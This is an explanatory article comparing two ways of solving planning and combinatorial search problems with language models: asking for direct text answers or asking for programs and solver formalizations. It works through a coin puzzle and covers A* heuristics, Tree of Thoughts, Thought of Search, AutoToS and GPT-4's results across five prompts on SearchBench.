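# Asking Language Models for Programs or for Answers: Prompting for Planning and Combinatorial Search

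## Search problems, and two ways to ask a language model for a solution

Solving a search problem means finding a series of choices that leads from a starting situation to a goal without breaking any rules. Usually the solution should also keep some quantity, such as distance or time, as low as possible. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, solving a sliding-tile puzzle and drawing up a timetable are all search problems. The task is usually called planning when the choices are actions to carry out in order, and combinatorial search when the choices select or arrange items from a large number of possibilities. The two overlap a good deal, and the same methods work for both.

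A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it. Someone with a search problem can ask such a model for a solution in two ways. The first is to ask for a *direct answer*, a solution the model writes out in text, with or without written reasoning, while no code runs. The second is *program generation*, in which the model writes code and a computer runs it to produce the solution.

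### States, actions and costs

The example is a cut-down version of a puzzle from SearchBench. *Navigating the Labyrinth* (Borazjanizadeh, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) introduced this benchmark, which consists of well-known puzzles with altered rules. Five coins have values of 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9 and taxes of 1, 4, 2, 2 and 3, respectively. The task is to pick coins one at a time, using each at most once, so that their values add up to exactly 12 and the total tax is as low as possible. Order matters because a coin smaller than the one before it must be even, and a larger one must be odd. The first coin can be any of the five.

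These rules, with the numbers left blank, make up a *problem type*. The five coins, their taxes and the target are one *instance* of it.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to determine what can happen next. For the coins, it consists of the unused coins, the sum so far and the last coin picked, which is needed to apply the even-odd rule. An *action* moves from one state to another, here by picking a coin, and each action has a *cost*, here the tax. The *successor function* is the rule, or the code, that lists every state reachable in one step. After a first coin of 3, it lists only the states reached by adding 5 or 9, because 4 and 8 are larger than 3 but even. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) sets out the standard definition, in which an initial state, a successor function and a test for the goal are enough to specify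 a problem. A program can generate the states it needs instead of storing the full map, which is often far too large.

Applying the successor function repeatedly produces a tree of paths. If every state offers b choices, there are b paths of one step, b × b of two steps, and b^d of d steps. With b = 12 and d = 14, the median values among SearchBench's instances, there are about 1.3 × 10^15 paths, which would take a computer about forty years to check at a million per second. The formula gives an upper bound, since rules and dead ends remove branches. For example, five coins allow 325 ordered selections, but only eleven of these satisfy the even-odd rule and stay at or below 12.

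Borazjanizadeh and colleagues grade solutions at three levels. A *feasible* solution breaks no rule. A *correct* one is feasible and reaches the goal. An *optimal* one is correct and has the lowest cost.

| Coins, in order | Sum | Tax | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3 | 12 | 4 | Not feasible: 3 is smaller than 9 but odd |
| 3, 5 | 8 | 3 | Feasible, misses the target |
| 3, 5, 4 | 12 | 7 | Correct |
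| 8, 4 | 12 | 6 | Correct |
| 3, 9 | 12 | 4 | Optimal |

The last three rows are the only correct solutions. A short program called a *verifier* can check the first two levels in one pass through the proposed list. It can't check optimality this way, because (8, 4) alone doesn't show that a lower-cost answer exists. Grading optimality requires knowing the lowest cost beforehand, so Borazjanizadeh and colleagues ran their own search program on every instance.

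### How a program searches

Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes, then backs up to the most recent state with an untried choice. It needs little memory, but it stops at the first solution it finds, whether or not a better one exists. If it tries the coins from smallest to largest, it picks 3, then 5, then 4, reaches 12 and stops with a tax of 7, the highest of any correct answer.

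Breadth-first search examines all paths of one step, then all paths of two steps, and so on. The first solution it finds has the fewest steps, but is guaranteed to have the lowest cost only if every step costs the same. If the search tries large coins first, it finds (8, 4) before (3, 9) and returns a tax of 6. It must also keep whole layers of the tree in memory.

A* (pronounced "A-star") guides its search with a *heuristic*, an estimate of the cost of getting from a state to the goal. For each unfinished path it computes f = g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. It keeps the paths in a queue, repeatedly removes the one with the lowest f, and stops when the path it removes has reached the goal.

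The guarantee of least cost holds if h is *admissible*, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Suppose A* removes a complete path of cost C from the queue. Every path left in the queue has an f of at least C, because A* removes the path with the lowest f first. Since h does not overestimate, any solution that extends one of these paths costs at least that path's f. Every solution not yet found extends one of them, so none costs less than C.

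For the coins, one admissible h comes from the tax per unit of value. The 8 has the lowest rate, 2/8, so collecting a missing amount m costs at least m/4. With h = m/4, the opening coin 8 has f = 2 + 1 = 3, the lowest of the five. A* extends it and finds (8, 4), a complete solution. Its f is 6, so A* leaves it in the queue and next extends the opening coin 3, which has f = 3.25 and leads to (3, 9) with f = 4. The paths that open with 5 and 9 lead to no lower tax, so A* returns (3, 9).

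Now let h be the missing sum, which looks just as natural. The path that opens with 3 gets h = 9, although its true remaining tax is 3, so its f rises to 10. The solution (8, 4) still has f = 6, so A* takes it out first and returns it, with a tax of 6.

Programs that never re-examine a state need h to have a slightly stronger property, *consistency*, which means that h never falls by more than the cost of the step from one state to the next. The estimate m/4 is also consistent.

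### What NP-hard means

Most of SearchBench's problems are NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Finding a solution can be much harder than checking one. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate this with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than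 trying all the groups. Whether polynomial-time methods exist for such problems is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026.

NP-hardness describes how the work grows over a whole problem type, so an instance with five coins is still easy. It also does not mean that the work must grow exponentially. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) solves a standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, n. That refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had relied on, but it does not mean that the problems have become easy in practice. OpenAI announced an algorithm of the same kind in the same week, and Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses,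 which covers everything a computer could hold in memory. Conversely, Fortnow points out that existing software may work well on the cases people care about even if no method is fast on all of them.

### Solvers and the languages they read

Much of that software takes a description of the problem and does the searching itself. We call any such software a *solver*.

One common way to describe a search problem is as a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which consists of variables, the values each may take, and constraints that the values must meet together. In a Sudoku, the cells are the variables, the digits 1 to 9 are the values, and the constraints forbid repeats in any row, column or box. Constraint solvers typically assign one variable at a time and abandon a partial assignment as soon as it breaks a constraint. They also use earlier assignments to rule out values for the remaining variables.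 Many solvers can also minimize a numerical objective.

A SAT solver works on the simplest version, where every variable is true or false and the constraints form one logical formula. It returns values that make the formula true, or reports that there are none. To encode the coins, one variable might stand for "the first coin is 9" and another for "the second coin is 3", with a clause that rules out both being true. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, such as Microsoft's Z3, extend this to formulas about integers, real numbers and data structures such as lists, so a user can write "the coins add up to 12" as ordinary arithmetic.

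Planning has its own language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a competition between planning programs. A PDDL description consists of a *domain*, which lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a *problem*, which gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. For the coins, the domain would have a single action, picking a coin. Its preconditions would be that the coin is unused and that the even-odd rule permits it after the last one, and its effects would update the sum, the tax and the last coin. The problem would list the five coins and the target. Together, the preconditions and effects serve as a successor function. A program called a planner reads the domain and the problem and searches for a plan.

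### Four things a model can write

Sharon describes two approaches in earlier work on language models and planning: the model either writes the whole plan or only translates the problem into PDDL for a planner to solve. The model can also write a program that contains its own search. Because it matters whether that program covers one instance or the whole problem type, there are four kinds of output to distinguish.

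When asked for a direct answer, the model should output the list [3, 9]. It may first write intermediate steps, such as "open with 8, tax 2, 4 still missing", which are known as a *chain of thought*. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought. Either way, the model has to do every addition and apply the even-odd rule at every step, and to guarantee the optimum it has to account for all eleven partial selections. That is manageable here, but one of SearchBench's own coin instances has 36 coins and a target of 229.

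A program for this instance can have the numbers typed straight into it:

```python
from itertools import permutations

tax = {3: 1, 4: 4, 5: 2, 8: 2, 9: 3}

def feasible(seq):
    return all((c % 2 == 0) == (c < prev)
               for prev, c in zip(seq, seq[1:]))

found = [s for n in range(1, 6) for s in permutations(tax, n)
         if sum(s) == 12 and feasible(s)]
print(min(found, key=lambda s: sum(tax[c] for c in s)))
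```

The program goes through all 325 ordered selections and prints (3, 9). The model did none of the arithmetic, but it had to express the rule correctly and choose a method that finishes in time. This method would not finish in time for 36 coins, which have more than 10^41 orderings.

A program for the whole problem type takes the coins, the taxes and the target as inputs. This one uses A* with the estimate from above:

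```python
import heapq

def successors(seq, coins):
    for c in set(coins):
        if seq.count(c) < coins.count(c):
            if not seq or (c % 2 == 0) == (c < seq[-1]):
                yield c

def solve(coins, tax, target):
    rate = min(tax[c] / c for c in coins)
    queue = [(rate * target, 0, ())]
    while queue:
        f, g, seq = heapq.heappop(queue)
        missing = target - sum(seq)
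        if missing == 0:
            return seq
        for c in successors(seq, coins):
            if c <= missing:
                cost = g + tax[c]
                estimate = cost + rate * (missing - c)
                heapq.heappush(queue, (estimate, cost, seq + (c,)))
```

Given the five coins, their taxes and the target 12, `solve` returns (3, 9). The same function works for a new instance with new inputs, but somebody still has to extract those inputs from the problem's wording. With one of SearchBench's prompts, the model does this too, in a separate function called `initialize`.

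Because one program is used for every instance, a mistake in it carries over to all of them. A coin program that GPT-4 wrote for SearchBench contains two such mistakes. It sets the "last coin" to 0 at the start, so every opening coin counts as larger than its predecessor and has to be odd, which rules out (8, 4) and anything else that opens with an even coin. It also uses the missing sum as h, which GPT-4 wrongly labelled admissible in a comment. Neither mistake makes the program crash. A *silent failure* occurs when a program runs and returns a well-formed but wrong solution.

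The fourth possibility is *formalizing*: the model states the problem for a solver and writes no search at all. Three positions are enough for the coins, because the three smallest already add up to 12. In plain notation, which the model would have to put into the solver's own syntax, the output is:

```text
s1, s2, s3 each take a value from {0, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9}   (0 = no coin)
s1 + s2 + s3 = 12
no coin appears twice
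no coin follows a 0
a coin smaller than the one before it is even; a larger one is odd
minimize tax(s1) + tax(s2) + tax(s3)
```

A constraint solver that can minimize returns 3, 9, 0. A plain SAT or SMT solver cannot use the last line and may return any correct solution, such as (8, 4). The user then adds the constraint that the tax must be below 6 and runs the solver again, which yields (3, 9). When the user lowers the limit to 4, the solver reports that no solution exists, which proves that 4 is the least tax. These results depend on the model translating the puzzle correctly. If it leaves out the even-odd line, the solver can return (9, 3), which meets every constraint the model wrote but breaks a rule of the puzzle.

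## What theory says about searching in text and searching with a program

The simplest argument against asking a model for a direct answer is that the model has to get every step right itself, and the chance of doing so shrinks with each step. If each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability (1 − e)^n. At e = 1%, that is about 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the best-known form of this argument to a 2023 post in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun called models that answer this way doomed.

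The same formula also gives reason for hope, because an improvement that barely shows on a one-step test can make tasks ten times as long feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the length of task that a model completes with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(1 − e). With an error rate of 1% per step, a model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. With 0.1% it is 693 steps, and with 0.01% about 6,900.

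### When steps are not independent

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions behind the formula with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

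Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the chat history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors.

These two effects relate to the formula differently. Earlier errors cannot make flawless runs rarer, because a flawless run has none, but they make recovery harder once something has gone wrong. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model of this effect as an intuition, without fitting it to data. If the error rate is q in a clean context and every earlier error adds c to it, the expected error rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 1% and c = 5 percentage points, it reaches about 11% by step 50.

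Length does affect runs that have had no errors, and it can make the true curve steeper than (1 − e)^n. In the repetitive tasks of *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy held steady up to a characteristic length and then fell sharply. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) derives an exponential decline from theory, but the derivation relies on a hypothesized per-step error rate.

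If a model notices nine out of ten of its mistakes and fixes them before building on them, an error rate of 1% acts like 0.1%, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Written reasoning gives a model room to make these corrections. Sinha and colleagues found that without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions in a single turn, while the reasoning model R1 managed over 100 and GPT-5, in 2025, over 2,100. Planted errors did not affect the reasoning models.

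Arbuzov and colleagues dispute the exponent. They argue that in ordinary text only about 9% of tokens (the word pieces a model writes) depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. The exponent should then be the number of key tokens, k, which may grow much more slowly than n or even level off. They describe this argument as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured its terms together on one benchmark. The argument is plausible for an essay but helps much less with a long plan, where every move has to be legal and k therefore grows at least as fast as the number of moves.

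When a model writes a program, its risk of error does not compound with the number of search steps, because the program's length does not depend on the instance. The model can still write the program incorrectly, but it takes that risk only once, and the computer then carries out millions of steps with practically no errors.

### Tree of Thoughts

A chain of thought follows a single path, so one bad early step can spoil everything after it. In 2023 Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed Tree of Thoughts, in which an ordinary program runs a search and calls a language model for each part of it. One of their test problems was the Game of 24, where the player makes 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. A state is the list of numbers left, and an action replaces two of them with the result of one operation.

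For the numbers 2, 4, 7 and 8, the search goes like this:

1. The program sends the model the list and asks for possible next steps. One reply might be "8 ÷ 2 = 4, leaving 4, 4, 7".
2. It sends each new list back to the model and asks how likely it is to lead to 24.
3. It keeps the five lists with the best ratings and drops the others.
4. It repeats this until one number is left. From 4, 4, 7 the path might continue with 4 × 7 = 28 and 28 − 4 = 24.

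The successor function and the heuristic are both model calls. Sharon explains how this differs from classical search. The state is the whole text so far, so two routes to the same numbers count as two states unless the program extracts the numbers and compares them. Asking the model twice about the same state can produce different successors. The cost so far and the estimate of the remaining cost have no natural definition, so the proof that A* finds a least-cost solution does not carry over without further work.

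If the program keeps m lists at each level, considers b successors of each and goes L levels deep, it has up to b × m × L states to rate. With m = b = 5 and L = 3, that takes 75 calls for one puzzle. *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) used b = 3 and also counted the calls that propose steps, which gave 15 + 45 = 60. The later version of the paper gives a figure of about 100, based on Yao and colleagues' own report. GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 medium-difficulty puzzles with this search, compared with 4% with a chain of thought.

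### Thought of Search

The later version, *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), judges such methods by two standard properties of algorithms. An algorithm is *sound* if every solution it returns is valid, and *complete* if it always finds a solution when one exists. Tree of Thoughts is neither. The model may propose a step that uses a number twice, which can lead to an invalid solution. It may also rate a promising list as hopeless, so the program drops the only path to 24. Even with perfect ratings, the search fails if the model never proposes a step that leads to a solution. Asking for a direct answer, with or without a chain of thought, guarantees neither property.

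A checker that rejects illegal steps would restore soundness. Katz and colleagues reply that someone with such a checker may also be able to generate the legal steps with it, in which case the search no longer needs the model. They therefore ask the model for a successor function and a goal test in Python, and plug them into ordinary breadth-first or depth-first search. A person who understands the problem reads the code and tells the model about any errors.

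Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search* (2026), define the two properties for each piece of code:

| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Successor function | Lists only states that one legal step can reach | Lists all of them |
| Goal test | Never accepts a state that is not a goal | Never rejects a goal |

If both pieces are sound, every solution the search finds is valid. If they are also complete, and the search has enough time and memory, failing to find a solution proves that none exists. Under the same conditions, breadth-first search is guaranteed to find a solution with the fewest steps if there is one. The faulty coin program in the previous section had a sound but incomplete successor function, since it rejected even opening coins.

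Katz and colleagues tried the method with GPT-4 five times on each of four problem types: the Game of 24, 5 × 5 crosswords, BlocksWorld (rearranging stacks of blocks) and PrOntoQA (deriving a statement from given facts and rules). They compared the number of model calls with the number other methods would need on the same instances. ReAct prompts the model for one action at a time, while RAP and LATS sample many paths through the tree.

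| Model calls for the whole set | Game of 24 (1,362 instances) | Crosswords (20) | BlocksWorld (502) | PrOntoQA (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1,362 | 20 | 502 | 4,000 |
| ReAct | 4,086 | 200 | 8,032 | 24,000 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 102,000 | 5,000 | 201,000 | 600,000 |
| RAP | 245,000 | 12,000 | 482,000 | 1,440,000 |
| LATS | 286,000 | 14,000 | 562,000 | 1,680,000 |
| Thought of Search | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
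| Success rate of Thought of Search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only the figures for Thought of Search are measurements, averaged over the five attempts. The others are projections from formulas like b × m × L, with the same limits for every method. The gap between the measured and projected figures is so large that the exact limits hardly matter. The generated code worked through all 1,362 number puzzles in 2 to 7 seconds on a laptop-class processor, about as long as one call to GPT-4 took at the time. For accuracy, Katz and colleagues rely on earlier reports, such as RAP's 94.2% correct answers and 78.8% correct proofs on PrOntoQA.

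The comparison is less fair on crosswords. Katz and colleagues gave their program ten candidate answers for each clue, always including the right one, whereas Tree of Thoughts had to get its candidates from the model. Code can check whether words cross properly, but it cannot interpret a clue. The two to four calls also produce only the functions, so every instance must already be in a form the code can read.

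A perfect score does not prove that code is correct, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. The goal test in their printed example checks whether the last number equals 24 exactly. The puzzle 3, 3, 8, 8 has one solution, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which Python's rounded decimals put slightly below 24. The test rejects this result, so the search would report a solvable puzzle as unsolvable. The example in their earlier version avoids the problem by allowing a small margin.

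### Tests in place of a human reader

Cao and colleagues' system, AutoToS, replaces the person who reads the code with a series of tests. It first runs the goal test on states with known answers, such as [24], which is a goal, and [24, 1], which is not. It then runs a breadth-first search on a few instances and checks for crashes, timeouts and changes to the input. A quick check written for the problem type can also catch obviously illegal steps. In the Game of 24, for example, each new list must have exactly one number fewer than the last. Finally, AutoToS compares the successor function's output with known successors. After each failure, it sends the model the offending state and prompts it to explain the mistake and revise the code.

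With the quick check in place, GPT-4o's first attempts solved an average of 70% of the number puzzles, 40% of the crosswords and 76% of the instances of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. After the full series of tests, the averages rose to 100% for the number puzzles and crosswords and 93% for Sokoban. BlocksWorld and PrOntoQA were at 100% from the start. This took GPT-4o between 2 and 5.8 calls per problem type, compared with 2.2 to 3.8 for GPT-4 with a human reader. The smaller GPT-4o-mini needed the most calls on BlocksWorld, up to 10, and still averaged only 83% there.

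A program can still fail in ways the tests don't cover. One Sokoban program written by Llama 3.1-70b treated any square that was not a wall as free, even if a box stood on it. Without the quick check, this program passed every test but solved none of the instances correctly. Cao and colleagues therefore validate each solution separately and state that passing the tests guarantees neither soundness nor completeness.

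They also left out large instances, which remain hard even with correct code. In the Game of 24, a list of k numbers has k(k − 1)/2 pairs to combine, with six possible results for each pair. Four numbers lead to at most 1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573 states. Five lead to about 274,000 and six to almost 25 million. Cao, Katz and colleagues note on their *Thought of Search* project page that with about 32 numbers, the count exceeds the number of particles in the known universe. Blind search becomes impractical long before that point, so the program needs a good heuristic.

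### Searching with fewer queries

A search that uses the model throughout can also be made to need fewer model calls. Pendurkar (2026) applies Levin Tree Search, a method from 2018, to Tree of Thoughts. The search is guided by the probabilities a language model assigns to what it writes, so it needs no separate calls for ratings. It always extends the state with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. In the original method, the number of states extended before reaching a solution is at most that solution's ratio. For a solution three steps deep, the bound is about 6 if the model gives each right step a probability of 80%, and 375 if it gives each 20%.

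Pendurkar also proves a bound for the pruned trees of Tree of Thoughts. With a fixed budget of queries, the method matched or beat the other searches on three types of problem with four models. The bound limits the amount of work but does not guarantee that the steps the model proposes are legal.

For a robot, checking whether a single action is possible may require a physics simulation, which can take more computation than calling the language model. *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts queries to the simulator and allows 20 per problem. In its method, Boomerang, the model writes a whole plan, the simulator runs it up to the first illegal action, and the model uses the error message to write a new plan.

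Boomerang solved 78% of 600 BlocksWorld problems within the limit, while the best of several classical planners solved 63%. On a set of delivery problems it solved 82%, compared with 4% for a version of Tree of Thoughts that searched depth-first and consulted the simulator. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute the gap to the model being able to change its whole plan after a failure, whereas in a tree search it can only choose among the next states.

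A simulator can validate a plan, but using it to list every successor of every state may take too much computation. This weakens the argument that a checker makes the model unnecessary. Boomerang's successful plans are sound because the simulator has validated them, but the method is incomplete because the model may never produce a plan that works.

### What a model can compute by writing

None of this shows that a language model cannot search in text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers before producing the next token. This fixed depth severely limits a transformer that has to answer at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the known results, essentially all of which place such models inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, however long the input. A wider circuit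 can do more at the same time, but it cannot carry out a longer sequence of steps that each depend on the one before.

Written steps remove that limit, because the model reads each token it has produced before computing the next. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, those with a polynomial-time method. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the proofs, the model typically writes down what the machine does at each step and uses the recorded movements to work out which part of its memory the machine reads next.

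In principle, a transformer could run breadth-first search or A* entirely in text. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They also don't make the search any shorter. For an NP-hard problem, a polynomial number of written steps is enough for every instance only if a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and a program faces the same limit.

Length and reliability therefore remain the obstacles to searching in text. Suppose a model writes out all 4,573 states of a Game of 24 and gets one in a thousand wrong, independently. The whole record will be correct about 1% of the time. For it to be correct 99% of the time, the error rate would have to be about two in a million. A model often doesn't need to write out every state, because it can guess that 8 ÷ 2 is a good start and reach 24 two steps later. But guessing can't prove that a puzzle has no solution,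 or that no better solution exists. A program has the clearest advantage on these tasks, because they require accounting for every alternative in some way.

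## Five prompts compared on one benchmark: SearchBench

Borazjanizadeh and colleagues tested how much programs help by giving GPT-4 and several other models the same puzzles with five prompts. Two prompts called for a direct answer and three for a program. The results date from 2024, although a journal version appeared in 2026.

SearchBench has 1,107 instances of 11 problem types, about 100 of each. It alters the problems' rules so that a model can't succeed by reusing a solution memorized during training.

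| Category | Problem type | Task | Keep low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 8 Puzzle | Slide numbered tiles into descending order | Moves |
| Puzzles | 8 Puzzle Words | Slide letters to spell given words, moving the gap only diagonally | Moves |
| Subset sum | Coin Exchange | Reach a sum under the even-odd rule | Tax |
| Subset sum | Water Jug | Fill buckets using jugs of fixed sizes; no bucket may ever hold more than the next one | Actions |
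| Sorting | Color Sorting | Sort balls by color among three tubes | Moves |
| Sorting | Restricted Sorting | Sort blocks, moving each only to an empty stack or one of its own shade | Cost, which depends on the destination |
| Under-determined systems | Magic Square | Fill a grid so that certain lines have given sums | Sum of all numbers |
| Under-determined systems | Consecutive Grid | Fill a grid so that every row and column only rises or only falls | Sum of certain lines |
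| Pathfinding | Traffic | Cross a city, stopping in every district | Travel time |
| Pathfinding | Trampoline Matrix | Cross a grid with a set number of diagonal jumps | Jumps |
| Pathfinding | City Directed Graph | Follow one-way roads, visiting two cities exactly twice and the others at most once | Steps |

Every instance has a solution and the arithmetic is basic, but the number of possibilities makes the puzzles hard. Breadth-first search did not finish some of the easiest instances within 12 hours. The A* programs that Borazjanizadeh and colleagues wrote themselves took a median of 0.07 seconds per instance and never more than ten minutes.

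### One puzzle, five prompts

A small City Directed Graph puzzle shows how the prompts differ. It has ten cities, and the traveler starts in U and must visit A and X twice each. The shortest route is U, L, O, A, X, Y, A, X.

The *zero-shot text* prompt contains no worked examples (hence "zero-shot"). It tells the model to solve the puzzle step by step, using only text, and to finish with a list. GPT-4 answered U, L, O, A, X, A, X. This is the shortest route with the Y missing, but no road leads from X to A, so the answer is not feasible.

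The *four-shot chain-of-thought* prompt adds four solved puzzles, one from each of the other categories. Each solution shows the state in text characters as it proceeds. With this prompt, GPT-4 wrote down the roads out of each city before choosing one. At Y it listed six roads, none of which went to Q, but then moved to Q.

The examples may not have helped much with searching. All four go more or less directly to a solution, and none includes an abandoned branch. The water jug example comes closest, with a change of plan when the last bucket comes out one liter short. GPT-4's score with this prompt is therefore weak evidence of how well it could have done after seeing a complete search written out.

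With the *zero-shot code* prompt, the model writes a Python script and explains it in comments. GPT-4 wrote a script that ran a depth-first search without entering any city twice, then kept only the routes that visited A and X twice. No route can satisfy both conditions, so the script crashed on an empty list.

*A\* prompting* gives GPT-4 four A* programs, again from the other four categories, with long comments explaining why each part works. GPT-4 has to work out the new puzzle's states, actions and heuristic by analogy. Its program for the city puzzle stopped after two visits to A or X in total, instead of two to each, and returned L, O, A, X. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues' verifier graded this answer feasible but not correct.

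*Multi-Stage-Multi-Try* (MSMT) uses the same four examples but splits the work into two stages. GPT-4 first writes a general A* function for the problem type and an `initialize` function that holds one instance's data. Three tests then check that the code runs, that it returns a list, and that the list's items have the right data type. If the code fails any test, GPT-4 tries again. Once a version passes, GPT-4 receives the A* function and writes a new `initialize` for the instance to be solved.

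None of the tests checks whether the answer is right, so the retries don't reveal the solution. GPT-4's fifth attempt at the city puzzles passed. The function it wrote keeps a list of the remaining visits, in which each destination appears twice. On a harder map of 14 cities, the function returned an optimal route, while the other four prompts all led to infeasible answers.

### What GPT-4 scored

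GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of the instances correctly with zero-shot text and 1.4% with chain-of-thought examples. Zero-shot code raised this to 11.7%, A* prompting to about 17% and MSMT to 57.1%. Half of the correct MSMT answers were optimal, which is 28.6% of all instances.

Other models of the time followed a similar pattern. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rose from 13% with zero-shot code to about 22% with A* prompting, but Code Llama, an older and smaller model, hardly improved with the A* examples.

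The correct programs were often slow. Those that GPT-4 wrote without examples took on average 900 times as long as the hand-written A* programs, and those it wrote with A* prompting took 213 times as long.

The averages hide very large differences between problem types. Each cell below gives the percentage of GPT-4's answers that were correct, followed by the percentage that were optimal:

| Problem type | Zero-shot code | A* prompting | MSMT |
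|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Puzzle | 0 / 0 | 60 / 60 | 68 / 68 |
| 8 Puzzle Words | 5 / 5 | 23 / 21 | 65 / 65 |
| Coin Exchange | 1 / 0 | 31 / 0 | 95 / 0 |
| Water Jug | 7 / 6 | 8 / 0 | 95 / 0 |
| Color Sorting | 1 / 1 | 35 / 6 | 91 / 0 |
| Restricted Sorting | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Magic Square | 1 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 14 / 0 |
| Consecutive Grid | 2 / 0 | 9 / 8 | 27 / 27 |
| Traffic | 50 / 13 | 5 / 5 | 60 / 60 |
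| Trampoline Matrix | 27 / 22 | 4 / 4 | 53 / 46 |
| City Directed Graph | 28 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 51 / 45 |

The five-point gain from A* prompting depends on the 8 Puzzle. Over the other ten problem types, zero-shot code and A* prompting both average 12%. It also isn't clear that A* caused the gains that did occur. The A* prompt names an algorithm and shows four complete programs for similar tasks, while the zero-shot prompt does neither. A prompt with four programs that use some other search method would have separated the two effects.

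GPT-4 generally scored somewhat higher on easier instances, but the difference wasn't drastic. This makes sense for programs, because a harder instance mostly means different data for the same algorithm. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues also take the small difference as a sign that these problems are intrinsically hard to solve in text. But GPT-4 gave so few correct answers in text that its score could hardly fall further on harder instances.

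### Why plain code won at pathfinding

The average share of correct answers rose from 2% with zero-shot code to 21% with A* prompting on the eight problem types outside pathfinding, but fell from 35% to 3% on the three pathfinding types.

Borazjanizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the algorithm. On its own, GPT-4 mostly used depth-first search for pathfinding, which takes few lines of code and often finds a route, though not necessarily the best one. In City Directed Graph, 28% of its answers were correct but only 1% were optimal. A* needs a heuristic and more complex data structures, which leave more room for mistakes.

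Their audit of GPT-4's programs suggests an additional cause. They read 50 of its A* programs that had returned non-optimal solutions, in three pathfinding types and two puzzle types, and checked seven parts of each. The table gives the percentage of programs that handled each part correctly, leaving aside plain coding errors:

| Part of the program | Pathfinding | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 47% | 100% |
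| Goal state | 74% | 20% |
| Recording the path | 13% | 70% |
| Condition for stopping | 70% | 100% |
| Going through the successor states | 57% | 100% |
| Generating a new state | 87% | 100% |
| Admissible and consistent heuristic | 93% | 60% |

These figures cover only failed programs, so they show where GPT-4 went wrong but not how often. In the puzzles, the most common mistake was an incorrect goal. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues suspect that this is because the puzzles' goals differ from that of the conventional 8-puzzle. If they are right, the altered rules did reveal that GPT-4 was relying on memory.

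In pathfinding, the error was usually in the record of the route, where GPT-4 often left out the starting point. It probably copied this mistake from the prompt. All four example programs for pathfinding problems start with an empty list of actions, which is right for a puzzle whose solution is a list of moves. But a route has to include its starting point, so a program that copies the empty list returns an incomplete route. The answer L, O, A, X in the city puzzle is also missing its starting point, U.

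This could explain the whole deficit in Trampoline Matrix, where 51% of the A* answers were feasible but only 4% were correct, but not the deficits in the other two types. Only 24% of the A* answers in Traffic and 7% in City Directed Graph were feasible, whereas zero-shot code got 50% and 28% fully correct. The greater complexity of A* remains the better explanation for those two types.

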